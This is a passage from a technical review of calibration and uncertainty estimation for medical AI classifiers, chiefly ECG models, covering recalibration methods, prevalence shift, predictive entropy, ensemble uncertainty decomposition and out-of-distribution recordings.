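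| 0.6 to 1 | 20 | 80% | 60% (12) | 0.20 | 0.004 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is low, at 0.017, but the model overestimates the probability of illness by 20 percentage points for the patients it considers most likely to be ill. Those patients make up only 2% of the total, so this error has little effect on the ECE.

The same arithmetic can hide errors on a rare and dangerous condition. Suppose a model reads 10,000 recordings. For 9,800 of them it gives a probability of 0.1%, which is correct, so about 10 of these patients have the emergency. For the other 200 it gives 3% when the true probability is 12%, so about 24 of these patients have it. The ECE is only 200/10,000 × 0.09, or 0.0018, but at a threshold of 5% the model misses all 34 emergencies, while correct probabilities would have caught 24 of them.

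Binning can hide even more of the error. With ten equal-width bins, all 10,000 patients share a single bin because their predicted risks are between 0 and 0.1. If the model gave the 9,800 low-risk patients a risk of 0.28% instead of 0.1%, its overestimate for them would almost exactly cancel its underestimate for the other 200, and the ECE would be close to zero.

Averaging calibration error over many diagnoses can also hide miscalibration of individual ones. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that predict 25 conditions from intensive-care records and chest X-rays (not ECGs). One model that combined both sources had an average ECE of about 2 percentage points but was severely miscalibrated for individual conditions, especially rare ones.

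A model can also get a good Brier score without using any information about the patient. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. If a condition has prevalence $\pi$, a model that always outputs $\pi$ scores $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is tiny when $\pi$ is small. *MIRROR* (2026) gives an example from chest X-rays with 14 possible findings. The trained network scored 0.0453, against 0.0472 for the constant model. The network's ECE was also low, at 0.018, although it never reported 11 of the 14 findings. Calibration figures for rare conditions therefore mean little unless they are compared with those of a constant model.

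### Repairing the probabilities

Most methods for fixing miscalibration leave the trained network unchanged and apply a small correction to its output. Researchers fit the correction on labelled ECGs from patients they kept out of the training data.

Temperature scaling divides the network's score $z$ by a single number $T$ before the sigmoid or softmax turns it into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

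The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) describes choosing $T$ by minimising the negative log-likelihood, the kind of penalty that networks reduce during training. A $T$ above 1 pulls every sigmoid probability towards 0.5, which helps if the model is overconfident in both directions. It is unsuitable for the emergency department example, where a $T$ of 1.74 would raise the 3% to the correct 12% but would also raise the 0.25% to 3.1%, three times the true risk.

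Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers, a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

The intercept moves all the scores up or down together, and the slope spreads them out or squeezes them. In the example, $a=1.04$ and $b=1.6$ bring both groups' predicted risks almost exactly to their true risks.

Isotonic regression assumes no particular formula, only that the observed risk should never fall as the model's score rises. It works roughly as follows:

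1. Sort the labelled patients by score.
2. Compare the observed risk of neighbouring groups.
3. Wherever a higher-scoring group has a lower risk than the group before it, merge the two and use their joint risk.
4. Repeat until the risks never fall, and give each new patient the risk of the group their score lands in.

Isotonic regression merges neighboring groups whose observed risks are out of order. If four groups of 100 patients, ordered by predicted risk, have observed risks of 1%, 4%, 3% and 12%, the middle two merge and both become 3.5%. The method is flexible, so it needs a lot of data. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) compared it with Platt scaling, fitting both on 205 patients. Isotonic regression gave a calibration slope of 0.14, far below the ideal of 1, which means that its probabilities were far too extreme. Platt scaling gave a slope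 statistically compatible with 1, and the paper recommends it for small datasets.

### Eight uncertainty methods on pulse-sensor data

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (November 2025), Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods, including temperature scaling and isotonic regression. Their data came from a wrist sensor that measures the pulse with light, not from ECGs. For AF detection, they tested eight combinations of methods on two networks, using 25-second recordings. Besides single networks, they used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off, and deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks.

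These are the main results for the larger network. The entropy-based error compares the model's predictive entropy, which the next section covers, with how often the model is wrong. The last two columns use a threshold of 0.5.

| Method | ECE | Entropy-based error | AUC | AF recordings caught | Other recordings cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.098 | 0.062 | 0.84 | 64% | 86% |
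| Deep ensemble | 0.074 | 0.054 | 0.86 | 61% | 88% |
| Ensemble with temperature scaling | 0.075 | 0.149 | 0.86 | 61% | 88% |
| Ensemble with isotonic regression | 0.050 | 0.129 | 0.85 | 46% | 95% |

The best method depends on the measure. The ensemble with isotonic regression has the lowest ECE, while the ensemble without recalibration has the lowest entropy-based error. Bench and colleagues attribute this reversal mainly to the entropy-based measure, which compares two quantities on different scales. The best method also depends on the network. On the smaller one, Monte Carlo dropout with isotonic regression had the lowest ECE (0.048). Dawood, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty aware training to improve deep learning model calibration*, also found that different calibration measures favoured different models for heart MRI scans.

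The fall in recall from 61% to 46% matters more for patients than any of these rankings. Isotonic regression pushed the probabilities of many AF recordings below 0.5, but the threshold stayed at 0.5. The AUC hardly changed, so a lower threshold would recover most of the lost recall. Temperature scaling can't cause this problem in a yes-or-no task, because a probability above 0.5 stays above 0.5 whatever the temperature. A hospital that recalibrates its software therefore has to set the threshold again, preferably by weighing the harm of a missed case against that of a false alarm.

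Bench and colleagues also calculated the ECE separately for recordings with and without AF, and the repaired models often looked worse. That comparison is hard to interpret because even a perfectly calibrated model would fail it. Suppose a model correctly gives 200 patients a 12% probability of AF, so it is 88% confident that each does not have it. For the 24 patients with AF, its prediction is always wrong, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.88. For the 176 without AF, its prediction is always right, and the gap is 0.12. Lechuga López and colleagues group some of their errors in the same way, so those figures have the same flaw. A sounder check compares the probability of one diagnosis with the outcomes across all patients.

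The 15,377 test recordings also came from only 24 people, five of them without AF, so one unusual wearer could shift any of the figures in the table.

### New patients must resemble the old ones

Every recalibration method relies on new patients being like those in the data used to fit it. If the recordings become noisier or come from another device, the corrected probabilities can be too high or too low.

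*Grounding Predictive Reliability through Masked Observability* (2026) tested a network with one fitted temperature on PTB-XL, a public ECG collection. The network's expected calibration error was 0.024 on intact recordings and 0.079 when half of each recording was masked. A more elaborate correction reduced the error on masked recordings to 0.040.

*From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (Bench, 2026), a follow-up to the pulse-sensor study, used a variant of isotonic regression called Venn-Abers. It fits the regression twice for each new patient, once as if the patient were ill and once as if healthy, and combines the two results. This cut the ECE from 0.087 to 0.059. When Bench added random noise to the test signals, calibration deteriorated. False alarms rose from 409 to 3,746 among 9,580 recordings without AF, so specificity fell from 96% to 61%. The noise was artificial, and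 real movement or a loose sensor may affect the results differently.

Kidney-disease models in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) failed more severely. After isotonic regression, their ECE was 0.000 on data from the original source but above 0.68 on 100 patients from elsewhere. Their AUC also fell from 1.00 to about 0.5, so recalibration could not have fixed them. The 100 patients came from a small demonstration dataset, so this is a warning rather than an estimate of what usually happens.

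For ECGs, the change can be as ordinary as recording at home instead of in a clinic. In the conference abstract *From clinic to couch*, Jabareen (2026) trained networks on different mixtures of resting ECGs from clinics, long-term recordings, and ECGs that patients took at home with fewer, non-standard leads. On a home test set of 500 normal rhythms and 500 with AF, increasing the share of home recordings in training raised accuracy from 91.7% to 94.8%, reducing errors from 83 to 52. Uncertainty estimated with Monte Carlo dropout rose when the test recordings were of a type that was scarce in training.

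That rise suggests that a correction fitted on clinic ECGs may not work on ECGs recorded at home. The abstract doesn't report calibration error, so we don't know how far off the probabilities were. It also reports accuracy but not recall, so the 31 errors avoided could be missed AF, false alarms or both.

### When the condition becomes rarer or more common

A change in prevalence breaks calibration in a predictable way. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a patient is ill (the probability divided by one minus the probability) are the odds before the test multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the ECG. If the evidence is the same and only the prevalence changes from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ to $\pi_{\text{new}}$, then

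$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

Suppose a model is calibrated in a hospital where 10% of patients have atrial fibrillation, and a screening programme where 1% have it adopts the model unchanged. Correcting for the lower prevalence multiplies the predicted odds by 1/11. A patient given a probability of 50% then has a risk of about 8%, and one given 12% has a risk of about 1.2%. To act at a risk of 5%, the programme would have to set the threshold on the uncorrected output at about 37%.

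If prevalence rises instead, the model understates risk. With a rise from 2% to just over 8%, a patient whose predicted 3% risk would have been correct before now has a true risk of 12%, the same error as in the emergency department example. Recall and specificity at a fixed cut-off would not change, so a study reporting only those would miss the error.

This correction adds the same constant to the network's score for every patient, which is Platt scaling with a slope of 1. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) chooses the constant so that, in a labelled pilot group, the average corrected probability equals the share of patients with the condition. The method assumes that sick patients' recordings look alike in both places, which is doubtful for AF screening because it looks for early and brief episodes.

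### Overstated risk in ECG models

Developers often create a change in prevalence themselves. To stop a network from ignoring a rare condition, they show it patients with that condition more often during training or give those patients more weight. The network then learns probabilities as if the condition were common.

Ozek, Mohan and colleagues (2026) used data from 10,142 patients in *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*. Several of the researchers work for the company behind the model, which estimates the probability that the heart's main chamber pumps out 40% or less of its blood per beat. They tested it on 4,092 patients at three sites not used in training. The average predicted probability was 28.4%, but only 8.7% of the patients had the condition. The model's Brier score was 0.121, worse than the 0.080 it would have scored by predicting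 8.7% for every patient.

Platt scaling, fitted on 3,295 patients from the training sites, brought the average down to 8.6% and the Brier score to 0.061, while the AUC stayed at 0.878. The researchers converted the alarm threshold along with the probabilities, so the same patients got alarms and recall stayed at 81.2%. The original threshold of 0.45 corresponds to a true risk of roughly 10%, but a doctor who saw "45%" on a report would probably think the odds were nearly even.

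The largest test is by Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*. They ran EchoNext-Mini, a publicly released ECG model, on 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital and compared its output with later ultrasound scans. The model gives one probability for any structural heart disease and separate ones for 11 specific findings. The table shows some of these probabilities. The averages after correction for prevalence are calculated from the errors the researchers list.

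| Finding | Patients with it | Average probability | After correction | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any structural disease | 47.2% | 44.4% | 46.1% | 0.790 |
| Weak left ventricle | 16.0% | 39.9% | 21.6% | 0.835 |
| Weak right ventricle | 5.8% | 35.6% | 11.3% | 0.837 |
| Narrowed aortic valve | 5.1% | 40.4% | 4.6% | 0.783 |
| Fluid around the heart | 0.6% | 38.8% | 2.2% | 0.765 |

The overall probability was nearly right, but the probabilities for specific findings were far too high. The model gave similar errors on its own benchmark data, so the move to a new hospital didn't cause them. The probabilities look as if every finding had a prevalence of about 50%. The correction therefore applies the formula above with 50% as the old prevalence and the rate in the training data as the new one, and it needs no scans from the new hospital.

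Platt scaling on the hospital's own patients did better for some findings. It matched the average for every finding, and for fluid around the heart it was the only correction that did better than a constant prediction. That result is uncertain, though, because most ultrasound reports left the field for fluid empty and the researchers counted those patients as healthy. All 45,878 patients had been sent for a scan, so the results don't describe screening of the general public.

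A constant shift does not always correct a model's probabilities. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG for Diastolic Dysfunction in Congenital Heart Disease* found a calibration slope of 0.29 for a model that estimates pressure in the heart. Its probabilities were too high on average and too spread out, so recalibration had to adjust the slope as well.

Checking calibration requires enough patients with the condition. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Reply*, discuss an ECG model for weak hearts that they tested in a healthy population, where only 32 people (0.054%) had the condition, which they judged too few for a useful estimate of calibration. According to the same exchange, the model ranked patients almost as well in Kenya (AUC 0.96) as in development (0.973), but its cut-off did not carry over and had to be reset on local data.

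Many studies do not assess calibration. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Prediction of Sudden Cardiac Death* found that 3 of 20 studies reported it, and *Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Electrocardiography for the Diagnosis of Heart Failure* found no formal assessment in any included study. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm* describes a model that greatly overestimated the risk of future AF in a low-risk group. Adjusting the model to that group's baseline rate removed much of the error.

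## Predictive entropy: what it measures and how it is computed

A calibrated probability gives the chance that a patient has a condition. Predictive entropy uses the same probabilities to measure how far the model is from a definite answer. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one outcome and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. If the final probabilities of $K$ possible outcomes are $p_1,\dots,p_K$, then

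$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log_2 p_k$$

The quantity $-\log_2 p_k$ is the surprise of outcome $k$: 1 bit for an outcome with probability 1/2, and 3 bits for one with probability 1/8. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For a yes-or-no diagnosis with probability $p$, the formula becomes

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At $p=0.9$, the surprise is 0.15 bits for the likely outcome and 3.32 bits for the unlikely one, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits. The table also includes two simpler scores for comparison.

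| Probability of the condition | Predictive entropy (bits) | 1 minus the highest probability | Variance, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

Predictive entropy is symmetric because its formula treats both outcomes the same way, even when one is dangerous. A patient with a 5% chance of a blocked artery has the same entropy as one with a 95% chance, which is a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

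The scale of predictive entropy depends on the base of the logarithm. *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (2026), a study of pulse sensors, uses natural logarithms, so its maximum for a yes-or-no answer is 0.69, compared with 1 bit in base 2. The maximum also rises with the number of outcomes, to 2.32 bits for five. Some researchers therefore divide by the maximum to get a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. A cut-off from one study can't be reused in another without checking the units.

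### Scores that are easy to confuse with it

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for eye-disease screening, includes both entropy and highest-class confidence, which is the probability of the most likely outcome. For a single yes-or-no probability, the two rank recordings identically, as the table shows. With more outcomes they can disagree. Suppose a network assigns probabilities to four rhythms, giving 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 for one recording and 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 for another. The first is more uncertain by highest-class confidence (0.5 against 0.55), but the second is more uncertain by entropy (1.71 bits against 1) because its remaining probability is spread over three alternatives instead of one.

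The variance in the table, $p(1-p)$, is computed from a single probability and behaves much like entropy. Other studies use variance to mean how much a model's probabilities vary over several runs. Chen, Javadi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels*, used the standard deviation across runs as their uncertainty score. If every run gives 0.5, that standard deviation is zero, but the predictive entropy is at its maximum.

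Some ECG software also calculates the entropy of the patient's heart rhythm, for instance to measure how irregular the gaps between beats are. A textbook case of AF has very irregular beats, but a good network can still recognise it with a predictive entropy close to zero.

### Several predictions for one recording

A single network gives one set of probabilities, which does not show whether an equally good network would have given a different set. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles produce several predictions and average them.

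Monte Carlo dropout works as follows:

1. Train the network with dropout, which switches off a random share of its units at each training step.
2. Leave dropout on when a new recording arrives, and run that recording through the network many times, each time with different units off.
3. Average the probabilities of each outcome over the runs.
4. Compute the entropy of the average.

If five runs give AF probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.6, the average is 0.8 and its entropy is 0.72 bits. Real systems use more runs. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2019) used 25 in *Well-calibrated Model Uncertainty with Temperature Scaling for Dropout Variational Inference*. *Beyond Accuracy* used 50 to reduce random error, whereas earlier benchmarks had used 5 or 10.

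A deep ensemble replaces the repeated runs with separately trained networks, each starting from different random weights. Each network needs its own full training run, so most ensembles have only five to ten. Simão, Barandas and colleagues compared 30 trained networks with 30 dropout runs of one network on ECGs in *Study of Uncertainty Quantification Using Multi-Label ECG in Deep Learning Models*.

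Averaging over dropout runs changes the diagnoses as well as the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues tested AF detectors on ten-second ECGs from intensive care, one per patient, 123 of which showed AF. Averaging raised one detector's recall from 54% to 72% and its specificity from 86% to 88%. For another detector, which already caught 89% of the AF cases, recall rose by one percentage point.

The diagnosis also depends on how the runs are combined. Simão and colleagues took a majority vote for the diagnosis but calculated entropy from the average probability. If three runs give probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, then at a threshold of 0.5 the majority vote is negative, while the average of 0.62 is positive.

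### Dirichlet networks

Repeated runs take time, and a Dirichlet or "evidential" network avoids them. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over sets of probabilities, so it can express both a best guess and how firmly the data support it. The network's last layer produces a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each outcome, and in the usual form

$$\alpha_k=e_k+1,\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}$$

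Here $u$ is a separate uncertainty score that falls as evidence accumulates. With no evidence for either of two outcomes, both probabilities are 0.5 and $u$ is 1. With 99 units of evidence for each, the probabilities are still 0.5 but $u$ is 0.01. Predictive entropy is 1 bit in both cases, so only $u$ distinguishes a lack of evidence from strong evidence for both outcomes.

This method makes an assumption about the shape of the uncertainty, which Toure and Stephens (2026) consider a strong one in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. In the form above, for example, the distribution for a yes-or-no diagnosis can't have separate peaks near 0 and 1, so it can't represent an ensemble in which some members confidently predict yes and others confidently predict no. Training also doesn't guarantee that the evidence is meaningful. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, cites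 a 2022 proof that minimising a training penalty does not push a network towards accurate uncertainty about its own probabilities.

### Splitting the entropy in two

Two ensembles can have the same average AF probability for very different reasons. In the first, every member gives a probability of 0.5. In the second, half the members give 0.01 and half give 0.99.

| Members' probabilities | Average | Predictive entropy | Average of the members' entropies | Difference |
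|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half 0.01, half 0.99 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| The five dropout runs above | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 |

The usual interpretation is that the average of the members' entropies measures data uncertainty, because it is the doubt that remains within each member. The difference measures model uncertainty, because it comes from disagreement between members. Write $p_{m,k}$ for the probability that member $m$ of $M$ gives outcome $k$, and $\bar p_k$ for the average. Because the average of $p_{m,k}$ over members is $\bar p_k$,

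$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_k \bar p_k\log_2\bar p_k=-\frac1M\sum_m\sum_k p_{m,k}\log_2\bar p_k$$

Subtracting the members' average entropy leaves

$$H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)=\frac1M\sum_m\sum_k p_{m,k}\log_2\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}$$

The right-hand side, also called mutual information, is the members' average distance from their shared average, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when all members agree. If someone picked a member at random and drew a diagnosis from its probabilities, mutual information is the average number of bits that learning which member was picked would give about the diagnosis.

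If the interpretation holds, the split can help decide what to do next. With the first ensemble, the trace is likely ambiguous or noisy, so a repeat recording or another test may help. With the second, a cardiologist might read the trace easily, and the model may need more training on such cases. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes the split as standard for choosing which cases to label next, setting predictions aside and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

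### Adding up several diagnoses

In a multi-label ECG network, each diagnosis has its own yes-or-no probability and so its own entropy. Simão and colleagues used five labels (AF, normal rhythm and three kinds of conduction problem) and added the five entropies to give each recording a score between 0 and 5 bits.

Summing entropy over the labels hides which diagnosis is in doubt. A recording with probabilities of 0.1 or 0.9 on all five labels scores 2.35 bits. A recording with a probability of 0.5 for AF and 0.01 for the other four scores only 1.32 bits, although the network is as uncertain as possible about AF. The problem gets worse with more labels. Among the 71 statements of PTB-XL, probabilities of 0.01 on 70 of them add up to 5.7 bits, while a probability of 0.5 for a heart attack adds only 1 bit.

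The sum also counts shared uncertainty twice when diagnoses are related. For example, a network that can't distinguish AF from normal rhythm may give each a probability of 0.5, which adds 2 bits to the sum for a single yes-or-no question. The sum equals the entropy of the whole set of diagnoses only if they are independent.

A softmax output avoids double counting but can show false uncertainty when a patient has two conditions at once. For the patient in the first section who had two conditions, the sigmoid entropies are 0.53 bits each, while the softmax entropy is 1.03 bits, about the same as for a choice between two equally likely diagnoses.

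### Objections to the split

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the algebra but dispute what the two parts measure. They consider a model with no information about a case, so that every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. All of its uncertainty should come from this lack of knowledge, yet the split assigns 0.72 bits to the data and only 0.28 to the model. A Dirichlet network with no evidence gives the same figures. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the ensemble members predict "yes" with certainty and the other half predict "no" with certainty, so Wimmer and colleagues conclude that it measures disagreement between members more than lack of knowledge.

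They also object that mutual information depends on where the probabilities lie, even when their spread is the same. Two members with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.03 bits, while two at 0.75 and 0.95 have 0.06 bits.

Their experiments with image classifiers support the same conclusion. More training data should leave data uncertainty roughly unchanged, since the images themselves become no clearer, but in three of four tests the estimate started high and fell as more was added. When they shrank images of handwritten digits to three by three pixels, accuracy fell sharply while an ensemble's mutual information stayed close to zero.

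Young disputes the common definition of model uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. In one example, all the training cases come from a region where the labels are coin tosses, while the new case comes from another region, where a hidden switch sets the label. The mutual information for the new case is 1 bit. More data from the first region never reduces it, but one labelled case from the second region removes it. For an ECG network, the equivalent would be a new device whose signals the training hospital never records. Young also proves that disagreement within an ensemble can reflect how the networks were trained. Under some conditions the disagreement shrinks to zero while real uncertainty remains, and under others it is noise left over from the networks' random starting values.

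Small ensembles also limit the values predictive entropy can take. If all five members of an ensemble are completely certain, their average probability for a yes-or-no diagnosis can only be a multiple of 0.2, so predictive entropy can only be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that data uncertainty and model uncertainty constrain each other whenever data uncertainty is below $1/N$ bits for $N$ members. For example, if four members give a probability of 0 and the fifth gives 0.01, data uncertainty is 0.016 bits and model uncertainty is 0.005 bits. Data uncertainty is larger even though only one member is uncertain. Large networks are often this confident. In the paper's tests on small images, model uncertainty's share of the total fell to about 20% for the largest networks and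 rose when the ensemble had more members.

The choice of formula is also partly a convention. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) lists an alternative, reverse mutual information, which measures the distance from the average prediction to each member's prediction instead of the other way around. For the ensemble split between 0.01 and 0.99, it is 2.33 bits instead of 0.92, and it becomes infinite if any member gives zero probability to an outcome to which another gives a positive probability.

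Defenders of mutual information mostly give practical reasons for using it. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges its drawbacks but keeps it because it is widely used, has a conceptual basis and has worked in practice. The criticism also applies less to predictive entropy as a whole, which Wimmer and colleagues found behaved fairly sensibly in their experiments, than to its division into data and model uncertainty, which often did not.

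The ECG results of Simão and colleagues fit that pattern. On test recordings from the same sources as the training data, dropout and the ensemble gave total uncertainties with the same median and range, but dropout attributed more of the uncertainty to the data and less to the model than the ensemble did. Because the split can change with the method, a hospital should be wary of using it to explain why a result is doubtful.

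### Measuring doubt label by label

Sale, Hofman and colleagues, in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose to treat each diagnosis as its own yes-or-no question and to use variance instead of entropy. For one label with member probabilities $p_m$ and average $\bar p$,

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_m p_m(1-p_m)+\frac1M\sum_m(p_m-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is total uncertainty, the first term on the right is data uncertainty and the second is model uncertainty. For the ensemble split between 0.01 and 0.99, the total of 0.25 consists of 0.01 data uncertainty and 0.24 model uncertainty. The pairs 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.75 and 0.95, now have the same model uncertainty, 0.01, which resolves the objection that the measure depended on where the pair lay.

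The objection about ignorance still applies to the variance formula, which assigns two-thirds of the total uncertainty to the data even when every probability is equally plausible. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) states that the label-by-label version avoids this problem, but the theorem of Sale and colleagues covers only total uncertainty.

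The score shows which diagnoses are uncertain. For one body scan with several tumours, an ensemble was nearly certain about melanoma but had high uncertainty of both kinds about lung cancer and lymphoma. Sale and colleagues suggest that an expert could then label more cases of those two diseases rather than of every disease. When they set aside the everyday photographs with the highest overall uncertainty, accuracy on the rest rose almost identically with variance, the new measure, and with entropy.

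Toure and Stephens point out that variance is close to zero for rare conditions. If half the members give a rare condition a probability of 0 and half give 0.02, the variance is 0.0001. The variance is the same if they are split between 0.49 and 0.51 on a common condition, although the first disagreement is larger relative to the average probability. They divide the variance by twice the average probability, which makes the rare condition's score 50 times the common one's. The sum of these scores over all outcomes approximates mutual information. The approximation is less accurate when members disagree strongly. For the ensemble split between 0.01 and 0.99, it gives 0.69 bits instead of 0.92.

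They tested the idea on 39,970 photographs of the retina, not ECGs, and measured how often the network graded serious disease as safe in the cases it answered. Averaged over different answer rates, using the score for the serious grades to decide which cases to set aside cut this risk by 35% compared with mutual information and by 56% compared with variance. Since missing a serious case is also the worse error in ECG triage, a separate score for each dangerous diagnosis is probably a better starting point than one total. That remains to be shown on ECGs, and Toure and Stephens found that the method used to generate the multiple predictions mattered at least as much as the choice of score.

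### Does higher entropy mean more mistakes?

Laves and colleagues proposed the uncertainty calibration error (UCE) to test this. It follows the expected calibration error, but it bins recordings by normalised entropy and compares the average entropy in each bin with the share of wrong answers:

$$\text{UCE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{error rate}_m-\text{average entropy}_m\bigr|$$

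Here $M$ is again the number of bins, not the number of ensemble members. For the score to be zero, the model must, for example, be wrong on 20% of the recordings with an entropy of 0.2.

Correct probabilities do not satisfy that requirement. If a yes-or-no model gives 0.9 to 1,000 recordings and is right about 900 of them, it is perfectly calibrated. Its error rate is 0.10 and its entropy is 0.47, so its UCE, the gap between them, is 0.37. If it gave 0.98 to the same recordings and still got 100 wrong, it would be overconfident, but its UCE would be only 0.04.

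In *Trustworthy deep domain adaptation for wearable photoplethysmography signal analysis*, Bench (2026) halves the entropy for yes-or-no tasks, which makes the two quantities match at probabilities of 0.5 and 1 but not in between. The calibrated model still scores 0.13 and the overconfident one 0.03.

The same mismatch appears in the original results of Laves and colleagues. After temperature scaling, one image classifier had an expected calibration error of 0.5% but a UCE of 5.3%. In their follow-up, *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020), Laves, Ihler and colleagues concede that entropy need not match the error rate in general, but defend the measure because they expect less uncertain predictions to be wrong less often. They also published the reviews that led a conference to reject the paper. One reviewer objected that binned errors of this kind are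 biased by an amount that depends on the model, which makes them unsafe for comparing models.

It is safer to plot the error rate against entropy separately for each diagnosis and check that errors become more common as entropy rises. Bench did this for AF detection from pulse signals, dividing the recordings by whether the patient had AF. Overall, higher entropy tended to go with more errors. But among the recordings with AF, the network misclassified every one in the lowest-entropy bin, where it was most confident, as free of AF. This happened whether the signals were clean, noisy or cleaned up by a second network.

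## Unfamiliar recordings: when entropy flags them and when it does not

Predictive entropy measures how close the choice is between the diagnoses a network knows. It does not directly measure whether the network has ever seen anything like the recording. Out-of-distribution recordings, which differ from the training data, come in three main kinds:

- noise: a loose electrode or a moving patient distorts the trace, sometimes until no heartbeat is visible;
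- an unseen disease: the trace is clean but shows a condition missing from the training labels;
- a new source: the device, the hospital or the patients differ from those behind the training data.

A recording can be unfamiliar in several ways at once, as when a new watch picks up an unseen rhythm while the wearer is walking. In *Meeting the unmet needs of clinicians from AI systems*, Elul, Rosenberg and colleagues (2021) treat unseen diseases and new sources separately because a network that handles one may fail on the other. They also point out that a new source can make the uncertainty estimate unreliable, since developers checked it only on data like that from the old sources.

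Unseen diseases are probably the hardest of the three to notice. An ECG with an unseen disease still has QRS complexes and T waves, and much of it may be normal, whereas a burst of static looks unlike anything in the training set.

### Why entropy can rise or stay low

Entropy often rises on an unfamiliar recording because part of the trace matches one diagnosis and part matches another, so no score stands out. In an ensemble, training also pushes the members to agree on the training data but not elsewhere, and when they disagree, their average probabilities move towards the middle. Neither effect is guaranteed, and a softmax output works against both because its probabilities must sum to 1 across the known diagnoses even when none of them fits.

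In a paced rhythm, a pacemaker triggers the heartbeats. Paced beats are often wide and can resemble left bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical pathways. Suppose a network trained without paced rhythms has four outputs (left bundle branch block, normal rhythm, AF and ventricular tachycardia) and gives a paced recording the scores 6, 1, 0 and 0. The softmax converts these scores to a 99% probability of left bundle branch block, with an entropy of 0.11 bits out of a possible 2. This wrong answer would be among the network's most certain, so an entropy cut-off would not flag it.

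Separate sigmoid outputs avoid the forced choice because they can all be low at once. Elul and colleagues built their network this way, with one yes-or-no output for each of ten rhythms, which did not include paced rhythm. In one example that contained only paced beats, all ten outputs stayed below 0.9, the threshold the researchers used for display. Two of the outputs were for normal-looking rhythms, so ten negative answers meant that the rhythm was neither healthy nor one the network was trained to recognize.

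That interpretation needs an output for normal rhythm. In a network with outputs only for abnormalities, such as the six-output network of Ribeiro and colleagues, a ten-second recording of an unseen disease and one of a healthy heart can both be negative on every output. Entropy does not separate them either, since ten outputs of 0.01 have a total entropy of only 0.8 bits out of a possible 10. When a known rhythm is also present, the outputs are no longer all negative. In another of the examples, which contained both AF and paced beats, the network correctly reported AF and gave no sign of anything else.

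### Confidence far from the training data

It would be reassuring if a network became less certain the further a recording lay from its training data. For a large family of networks the opposite is provable. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any recording $v$ and multiply every voltage by a growing number $t$, so that the input is $x=tv$.
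2. As long as no unit switches between zero and non-zero, every step of the calculation is linear, so each diagnosis score changes along a straight line.
3. The network has a finite number of units, and each can switch only a finite number of times along this path. Beyond some value of $t$, no unit switches again, and the score for diagnosis $k$ is $z_k=a_kt+c_k$, where $a_k$ and $c_k$ are constants.
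4. The gap between two scores is then $(a_1-a_2)t+(c_1-c_2)$, which grows without limit unless the slopes are equal.

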